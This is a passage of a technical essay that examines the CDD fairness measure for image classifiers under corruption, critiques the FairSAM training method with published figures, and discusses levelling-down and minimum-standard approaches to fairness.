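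Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups, though it would make the results less noisy, could further marginalise people who are already marginalised. An evaluator can instead publish each small group's counts and accuracies, and state the smallest disparity the test could have detected.

### Testing against a tolerance

A disparity can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Tang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a disparity is acceptable and which direction is harmful, then testing whether the true disparity exceeds that limit. They accept more false alarms in early screening, where missing a problem is worse, than in formal findings of a violation, where false accusations are the main concern.

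Suppose the limit is 2 points and the disadvantaged group loses 4.5 points more than the advantaged group, with a standard error of 1.75. Using a normal approximation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true difference is at least 1.6 points. This is good evidence of a disparity, but not of one that exceeds the limit.

Showing that a disparity is acceptably small takes even more data, because the whole interval must lie within 2 points of zero. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval in the example extends 3.4 points in each direction, so no result could meet this standard. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) points out that most methods report uncertainty but do not help an organisation choose between fixing the model, monitoring it, collecting more data and doing nothing. Here the sensible choice would be to collect more data.

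### Who defines the groups

Ceross and Zhu, citing earlier research, note that a fairness score can change when people are grouped differently or some are excluded, even if every prediction stays the same. Dai and colleagues divide age into only "young" and "non-young". If a model loses accuracy mainly on the very old, grouping them with middle-aged people will make the measured drop smaller.

Wrong group labels also make disparities look smaller. If a random 10% of the people recorded in each of two groups really belong to the other, the measured difference between the groups' drops will average 80% of the true difference.

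Even a correctly measured disparity may not be caused by the recorded groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Different proportions of men and women had chest drains and ECG wires, and the model treated these as signs of disease. Performance became equal when researchers balanced the test data for the drains and wires. An evaluator who finds a CDD between the sexes could make the same check by comparing men and women with the same equipment in their X-rays.

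Alloula and colleagues then built datasets in which a misleading feature of this kind caused a gap between two groups. Training methods that balanced those two groups left a gap of 7.2 points, about the same as the 6.4 points under ordinary training. Balancing by the misleading feature and the true label reduced it to 3.2 points.

With more than two groups, the evaluator must also decide what to compare each group with. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) tested five Dutch speech recognition models on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers talking to a machine. When they compared each group with the best-recognised one, the small version of Whisper had the largest average gap of the five models, 18.9 points. When they instead used native adults in telephone conversations as the reference, that model had the smallest gap,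 1.6 points, because it recognised those adults badly too.

Statistical methods cannot determine which groups matter. Lum and colleagues regard this choice as a judgement that requires knowing how people will use the model.

### Reporting a result

An evaluator can make a CDD much easier to interpret by following these steps:

1. Before the test, write down the groups, corruptions, main severity and largest acceptable disparity.
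2. For each group, publish the number of people and images, the source of the group labels, and accuracy on clean and corrupted images. With two groups, this gives all four accuracies.
3. Publish each group's signed drop, with the share of results that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right.
4. Subtract the advantaged group's drop from the disadvantaged group's and give a 95% interval for the signed difference. CDD is the size of this difference.
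5. Plot the signed difference and its interval at every severity, next to both groups' accuracies.
6. Repeat the training several times, report how much the signed difference varies between runs, and state how many comparisons the evaluation made.

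## Whether a smaller disparity makes a model fairer

Dai and colleagues introduced CDD together with FairSAM, a training method designed to lower it, and they treat a lower CDD as fairer. FairSAM had the lowest CDD of the methods they compared in each of their four main tests. In two of these tests, the network became more accurate for both groups on corrupted images. In the other two, it became less accurate for the group that had originally lost less accuracy, which also lowers CDD.

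### Sharpness-aware minimisation

FairSAM builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so ordinary training repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. SAM works in two steps:

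1. Move the parameters uphill by a distance ρ, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
2. Find the gradient at that point, go back to the original parameters, and take a downhill step from there using the new gradient.

In symbols, with w for the parameters, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient:

u = w + ρ × ∇L(w) ÷ ‖∇L(w)‖

new w = w − η × [∇L(u) + λw]

The size of the downhill step depends on η, and the λw term shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, as in much ordinary training. Dai and colleagues set ρ to 0.05.

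The extra step favours parameters surrounded by others that work almost as well. Suppose a network's only parameter could settle in either of two valleys. The loss in the narrow valley is 0 at the bottom and 0.125 at a distance of 0.05, while the loss in the wide one is 0.010 at the bottom and 0.011 at the same distance. Ordinary training favours the narrow valley because its lowest point is lower, whereas SAM favours the wide one because the worst loss nearby is lower.

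A wide valley may help with corrupted images because changing an image can have the same effect as changing the parameters. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel by a parameter and adds the results, giving w·x for an image x. Noise that changes the image by δ changes this sum by w·δ. Changing the parameters by (w·δ)x ÷ ‖x‖² would change the sum for the clean image by the same amount. A network that tolerates small changes to its parameters should therefore tolerate some corruption too. But noise corresponds to a different parameter change for every image, and the change may be larger than ρ, so SAM does not guarantee robustness.

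In practice, SAM makes one uphill move for a whole batch of images, using their average gradient. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* that this is a weaker test than a separate move for each image. If two images have opposite gradients, the average is close to zero, even though either image's loss would rise quickly in its own uphill direction. Batch size matters for the same reason. In the experiments of *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), SAM substantially improved results on new images only when it based each move on a small number of examples, such as 128. Making a separate move for every image would multiply the computation by the number of images in the batch, and SAM already takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

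### How FairSAM weights the training examples

FairSAM changes how much each training example counts. Every group has the same total weight, or budget, c, which Dai and colleagues set to 1. An example's starting weight is c divided by the size of its group. With 8,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, each member of the smaller group therefore counts four times as much. Within each group, the weights γᵢ should then solve this problem, where ℓᵢ is the loss of example i after its own uphill move:

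Maximise Σ γᵢℓᵢ, subject to Σ γᵢ = c and every γᵢ ≥ 0

Taken literally, this gives a single example the group's whole budget. The weighted sum reaches its maximum, c times the largest loss, only when the example with the largest loss has all the weight (unless several examples tie). Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, set up the same problem with the ordinary loss and reject this solution because it would make training very unstable and might prevent convergence. They subtract a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights, which spreads the budget over more examples. The table applies their solution to an invented group of four examples with a budget of 1.

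| Penalty α | Loss 3 | Loss 2 | Loss 1 | Loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.175 |

Dai and colleagues state their problem without such a penalty. They write that harder examples receive larger weights, so their program probably spreads the budget in some other way. Their released code should show how.

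To avoid a separate uphill move for every image, FairSAM uses the approximation that Zhou and colleagues developed for language models. It makes one shared move per batch, but multiplies each example's loss by a weight when calculating the direction:

gᵢ = aᵢ × ‖∇ℓᵢ‖

Here aᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. Zhou and colleagues derive this weight by assuming that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient. Under that assumption, reducing the loss after the shared move also reduces sharpness for individual examples. They estimate gᵢ by adding a small random change to the parameters, then subtracting it, and comparing the losses.

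The formula has no term for a person's group or that group's size. Dai and colleagues write that gᵢ takes group membership into account, presumably because they calculate it from losses already multiplied by the group weights. They also write that the method needs only one forward and backward pass per batch, but that can cover only the uphill move, since SAM needs a second pass for the downhill step.

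Their experiments include SAM without group weights and group weights without SAM, but not SAM with equal budgets for the groups and equal weights within each group. That comparison would show whether the emphasis on hard examples adds anything. On FairFace the two groups are about the same size, so equal budgets should change little, yet FairSAM's CDD was 0.72 points and SAM's was 2.14. The emphasis on hard examples may explain the difference, but so may chance, because FairSAM's results vary a lot between training runs.

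### Two ways to lower CDD

The table shows the published CDDs in percentage points. GroupSAM makes the uphill move only for the disadvantaged group's loss and trains on the other group normally.

| Test | Untreated | SAM | GroupSAM | GroupDRO | FairSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose, by age, snow (CelebA) | 7.47 | 5.76 | 4.60 | 4.38 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair, by gender, Gaussian noise (CelebA) | 10.77 | 4.07 | 3.74 | 1.97 | 0.73 |
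| Gender, by age, Gaussian noise (FairFace) | 3.04 | 2.14 | 1.88 | 14.47 | 0.72 |
| Fluid around the lungs, by gender (CheXpert) | 15.38 | 0.60 | 2.01 | 10.00 | 0.46 |

When the disadvantaged group loses more accuracy, a method can lower CDD by reducing that group's drop or by increasing the advantaged group's. On the big-nose task, FairSAM did both. The disadvantaged group's drop fell from 8.62 points to 4.99, which accounts for 3.63 points of the reduction in CDD. The advantaged group's drop rose from 1.15 points to 3.99, which accounts for the other 2.84. If the advantaged group's drop had stayed at 1.15 points, FairSAM's CDD would have been 3.84 points, only slightly lower than GroupDRO's.

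The next table shows the same calculation for every method in this test, in percentage points. The last two columns compare accuracy on snowy photographs with that of the untreated network. MSAM is a variant of SAM that needs less computation.

| Method | CDD | Reduction due to the disadvantaged group's drop | Reduction due to the advantaged group's drop | Snowy accuracy, disadvantaged | Snowy accuracy, advantaged |
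|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSAM | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.13 | +1.13 | +0.47 |
| SAM | 5.76 | 1.96 | −0.25 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| GroupSAM | 4.60 | 3.28 | −0.41 | +2.03 | +0.40 |
| GroupDRO | 4.38 | 3.53 | −0.44 | +3.26 | −5.49 |
| Reweighed | 4.00 | 0.26 | 3.21 | +0.11 | −3.66 |
| FairReg | 3.73 | 2.74 | 1.00 | −4.05 | −21.42 |
| FairSAM | 1.00 | 3.63 | 2.84 | +6.72 | −2.82 |

Simple reweighting cut CDD almost in half, but more than nine-tenths of the reduction came from the advantaged group losing more accuracy between clean and snowy photographs. The disadvantaged group gained about a tenth of a point on snowy photographs, which is too little to matter. FairReg cut CDD by half but made the network less accurate for both groups. The disadvantaged group's drop shrank only because its accuracy fell more on clean photographs than on snowy ones.

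Only MSAM, SAM and GroupSAM raised both groups' accuracy on snowy photographs, but they also have the three highest CDDs in the table. A ranking by CDD alone would place all three below FairReg.

FairSAM raised accuracy on snowy photographs for the disadvantaged group by far more than any other method did, but lowered it for the advantaged group. The published accuracies imply that about three-quarters of the test photographs show people in the advantaged group. In 1,000 snowy photographs, FairSAM would therefore make about 16 fewer mistakes than the untreated network on the disadvantaged group and about 21 more on the advantaged group. Accuracy on corrupted photographs fell for the advantaged group in both CelebA tests, although Dai and colleagues write that FairSAM gives equitable results "without compromising the performance of any subgroup".

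The chest X-ray results also cast doubt on whether lowering CDD requires group weights. SAM does not use group labels, yet its CDD was almost as low as FairSAM's, and the test was too small to distinguish the two. SAM also had a lower CDD than the untreated network in the other three tests. At least as measured by CDD, these results do not support Dai and colleagues' warning that methods for improving robustness can increase disparities.

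Models with similar CDDs can also perform quite differently. Corruption lowered accuracy for the two groups of patients by 5.08 and 4.48 points with SAM, and by 1.14 and 1.60 points with FairSAM. On corrupted X-rays, SAM was right for 75.6% of one group and 81.0% of the other, while FairSAM was right for about 80% of each.

### The argument that unequal drops are unfair

Calling a model fairer because its CDD is lower requires a moral argument. Dai and colleagues do not set one out in full, but it could go like this:

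1. A wrong answer harms the person it concerns.
2. Corruption causes wrong answers about people whom the model would have classified correctly from a clean image.
3. People do not choose their demographic group, and belonging to one does not justify a larger share of these mistakes.
4. Placing a larger burden on one group without justification is unfair.
5. Unequal drops are therefore unfair, and making them more equal makes the model fairer.

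Wrong answers from many systems cause harm, but the harm depends on the use and the type of mistake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, compare two uses of face recognition. When police search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government monitors visa compliance, a missed match can make someone appear to have broken the rules. They consider equal accuracy a suitable aim only when every mistake does the same harm, as when a system offers people left-handed or right-handed scissors. It is hard to say who benefits when a network labels a celebrity's nose correctly.

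The claim about causes is easier to defend, since the clean and corrupted images show the same people. But as the case of unequal base rates showed, a group with more ill patients can lose more accuracy even if every ill patient faces the same risk of a missed diagnosis. A defender of CDD could reply that the extra harm to the group still matters, for instance because the hospitals that serve it must deal with more missed diagnoses, but this is a different complaint from unequal treatment of similar patients.

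The argument also measures each group's burden from its accuracy on clean images. Equal losses preserve any gap in that accuracy, so someone who thinks the gap was unfair has no reason to want equal losses. They might even prefer the better-served group to lose more, if the other group gained from it.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that, if two models are otherwise alike, the one with more equal drops is fairer. Training methods rarely produce models that differ only in this way.

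### Three comparisons

In each pair below, one model is more accurate for both groups on the second set of images. The Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) test uses a different dataset instead of corrupted images. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the accuracy gap is an absolute value.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Accuracy gap | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
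| Big nose, CelebA to LFW | SAM | 59.46 | 41.89 | 17.57 | 2.10 |
| Big nose, CelebA to LFW | FairSAM | 53.41 | 40.58 | 12.83 | 1.88 |
| Blond hair, noise | GroupDRO | 91.32 | 90.52 | 0.80 | 1.97 |
| Blond hair, noise | FairSAM | 95.32 | 91.37 | 3.95 | 0.73 |
| Gender, noise (FairFace) | Untreated | 56.92 | 62.88 | 5.96 | 3.04 |
| Gender, noise (FairFace) | FairSAM | 63.70 | 75.36 | 11.66 | 0.72 |

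On LFW, FairSAM has a lower disparity and a smaller accuracy gap than SAM, but it is less accurate for both groups, by about 6 points for the advantaged group and 1 point for the disadvantaged group. If accuracy is what matters, neither group has a reason to prefer FairSAM. Both models are also right less than half the time for the disadvantaged group, which is worse than random guessing, and the lower disparity doesn't show this.

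Dai and colleagues ran the same test in the other direction, training on LFW and testing on CelebA. FairSAM again had a lower disparity than SAM, although both groups' drops were larger with FairSAM. The disadvantaged group lost 24.73 points instead of 23.07, and the advantaged group lost 12.25 instead of 8.51. (These accuracies give FairSAM a disparity of 12.48 points, not the published 10.66, against 14.56 for SAM.)

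For blond hair, the better model, FairSAM, also scores better on CDD. On noisy photographs, it was more accurate than GroupDRO by 4.00 points for men and 0.85 for women. GroupDRO almost equalised the two groups' accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at the accuracy gap would choose it, even though it was less accurate for both groups.

FairSAM has a better CDD than GroupDRO here, but this has little to do with how well off either group is. GroupDRO's CDD is worse because noise did less harm to women than to men, who lost about 2 points more. If women had lost as much as men, GroupDRO's CDD would have been zero, but its accuracy for women would have been almost 2 points lower.

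On FairFace, FairSAM raised accuracy on noisy photographs by 6.78 points for one group and 12.48 for the other. The group that was already ahead gained more, so the accuracy gap on these photographs almost doubled. CDD still fell, because the gap on clean photographs had grown to 12.38 points and noise now changed the gap little. The model therefore became fairer as measured by CDD but less fair as measured by the accuracy gap, even though both groups gained accuracy on noisy photographs.

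Some people in the group that gained less could still object. If an employer used the system to decide whose application to process automatically, a higher success rate for other applicants could put them at a disadvantage. When each person's result matters only to that person, as in a medical test, the growing gap is a weaker reason to reject the better model.

These pairs were chosen to show how the measures can disagree, so they do not show how often this happens. Worst-group accuracy is higher for the better model in every pair, as it must be whenever one model is more accurate than another for every group. Such a model can still have a larger CDD or accuracy gap.

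### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long raised a related objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is all that matters, a change that harms the better-off and helps nobody counts as an improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this levelling-down objection to fairness measures in machine learning.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first reclassify as high risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is reasonable when missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More white patients then go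 without follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, developers often do something like this because they require equality while trying to keep accuracy as high as possible. Accuracy falls least when a method changes predictions about which the model was unsure, and these occur in both groups. Moving the two groups towards each other therefore reduces accuracy less than raising one group all the way. When they ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360, the results improved for the disadvantaged group and worsened for the advantaged one. They also cite an earlier study in which most fairness methods for computer vision reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

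They count a loss to the better-off group as levelling down only if it isn't necessary to help anyone else. The reweighted network on the big-nose task comes close to a pure case, since the advantaged group lost 3.66 points on snowy photographs and the disadvantaged group gained almost nothing. FairSAM on the same task is harder to judge. It raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy higher than any other method in the test did, so the results don't show whether the advantaged group's loss was necessary.

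CDD is open to the objection in more ways than the accuracy gap is. When the disadvantaged group has the larger drop, any of four changes will lower CDD:

| Change | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Higher corrupted accuracy for the disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged group gains |
| Lower corrupted accuracy for the advantaged group | Advantaged group loses |
| Lower clean accuracy for the disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged group loses |
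| Higher clean accuracy for the advantaged group | Advantaged group gains |

Lowering the disadvantaged group's accuracy on clean images can reduce the disparity, but it harms the people the measure is meant to protect. It would not reduce the accuracy gap between groups on either clean or corrupted images.

Making the advantaged group's results more fragile also has very little downside if developers judge a model by its clean accuracy and its CDD. The face classifier described earlier is 90% accurate for both groups on clean photographs, but on blurred ones it is 85% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second. A developer could add a program that detects blur and deliberately gives more wrong answers for the first group, until accuracy for that group is also 70%. CDD would fall from 15 points to zero, with no change in clean accuracy.

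A model can also achieve a small disparity by ignoring the image. A program that answers "not blond" to every CelebA photograph is wrong about every blond person, but its accuracy is the same with and without noise, so its CDD is zero, lower than that of any method Dai and colleagues tested.

### Equality, priority and minimum standards

A strict egalitarian can accept the objection and still hold that equality is good in itself. On this view, levelling down improves a situation in one respect even when nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of abolishing public housing so that nobody has an unequal share of it. They note that most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can still judge such a policy worse overall.

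This reply helps CDD less than it seems to, because a strict egalitarian who cares how often the model is right about each group would want equal accuracy rather than equal drops in accuracy. FairSAM's network on FairFace has a CDD of less than 1 point but an accuracy gap of more than 11 points. To defend CDD, an egalitarian has to argue that changes in accuracy matter separately from its final level, for example because a new burden should fall equally on everyone.

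Equality can also have value because of its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this as a temporary step towards extending the right. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. Both places treated everyone alike by removing a benefit, but Jackson did so to avoid sharing it. Like Benton County, a developer could withhold a face recognition system from everyone until it worked acceptably for all groups. This would create pressure to improve the system, whereas secretly making it worse for one group would not.

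On another view, benefits to people who are worse off count for more, but harming the better-off has no value in itself. On the snowy photographs, FairSAM makes about 21 extra mistakes on the advantaged group for every 16 it avoids on the disadvantaged group. By this view, it is therefore preferable to the untreated network if a mistake about someone in the disadvantaged group counts at least 1.3 times as much as a mistake about someone in the advantaged group. For the reweighted network to be preferable, it would have to count about 100 times as much.

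*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes the most demanding version, maximin, which measures fairness only by the lowest accuracy in any group. Some training methods follow the same idea. SharpDRO, from *Robust Generalization Against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, applies a sharpness penalty to the hardest part of the training data, such as rare and very noisy images. It addresses a different problem from FairSAM because it divides the data by difficulty rather than by demographic group and trains on corrupted images.

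Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards. Each group must reach a set rate, such as a true positive rate of 70%, so lowering another group's rate does not help a method meet the standard. In their experiments on census data, raising the minimum rate of positive predictions increased the disadvantaged group's rate until it matched the other group's, after which both rose together. This usually reduces accuracy more than an equality rule does. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, supports minimum rates and demonstrates them by requiring a true positive rate of at least 70% for every group on a set of photographs of skin conditions. To protect people whose photographs are poor, a developer would have to set and check the minimum on corrupted images.

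Minimum standards and maximin both protect the worst-off group, but maximin in machine learning usually defines harm as low accuracy or high loss. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that a minimum standard can instead limit whichever harm matters, such as the denial of follow-up care. Minimum standards are therefore better suited to cases where corruption causes missed illnesses in one group and false alarms in another.

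A fairness rule can also keep an equality measure and forbid levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline that each group's results may not fall below. For systems that rank candidates, *Yielding Fairness* (2026) likewise requires that no group end up with more objections than it had at the start. For CDD, the rule could require a new model to have a lower disparity than the old one and to be at least as accurate on corrupted images for every group.

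FairSAM would satisfy this rule on FairFace and on the chest X-rays, where it improved corrupted accuracy for both groups, but it would fail in both CelebA tests. In the hair-colour test, the untreated network was about 2 points more accurate than FairSAM for men on noisy photographs, but its accuracy was almost exactly what it would have got by answering "not blond" every time. If it was mostly giving that answer, the rule would penalise a network that labelled some men blond and was sometimes wrong. A rule based on true positive and false positive rates would show whether FairSAM was worse at telling blond men from other men.

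Setting a baseline also preserves any advantage a group already has. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unfair advantage can be right when people compete for something scarce, such as university places or funding for college sports. They do not think this reasoning applies to cancer screening, because detecting one patient's cancer does not reduce another patient's chance of a diagnosis. The case for equalising performance drops at the advantaged group's expense is therefore stronger for a system that selects job applicants than for one that reads X-rays.

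### A warning or a goal

Most of these objections concern training or choosing models for a low CDD, and they have less force if an evaluator uses CDD only to find problems. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that, for equality measures in general, a gap is a useful warning that a system may be harming one group, but choosing models by the size of the gap encourages levelling down. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also criticise reporting only a single gap, because readers cannot tell who gained and who lost.

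CDD can work as a warning. The untreated chest X-ray model had a large disparity that a test on clean images alone would have missed, and that is a good reason to investigate. The remedy might be to train the model better, warn radiologists about poor images, or repeat the X-ray. None of these requires the developer to make CDD as small as possible.

A low CDD is much less informative, because it may mean that the model is robust for both groups, that corruption harms both badly, or that the model was poor to begin with. Dai and colleagues treat a low CDD partly as a target when they rank training methods and settings by it. They also report accuracy for each group, so readers can see when a lower CDD doesn't come with higher accuracy.

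Anyone who uses CDD as a warning must still choose a remedy. FairSAM balances the groups that show the disparity, but these can be the wrong groups to balance if a misleading feature causes the gap, as in the datasets that Alloula and colleagues built. One of these datasets used CheXpert and the same lung condition as Dai and colleagues' test, with pacemakers as the misleading feature. Alloula and colleagues applied four bias-reduction methods to four such datasets, using the groups that showed the gap. Overall performance on an unbiased test set was worse than with ordinary training in 10 of the 16 combinations.

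The same could happen with blond hair. If noise pushes the network towards "not blond", the people it misclassifies will be blond, whatever their sex. Balancing the training data by sex alone would leave blond men a tiny minority of the men. Balancing it by both sex and hair colour would address the cause more directly. The developer could check the result by comparing how often the network recognises blond men and blond women in noisy photographs.
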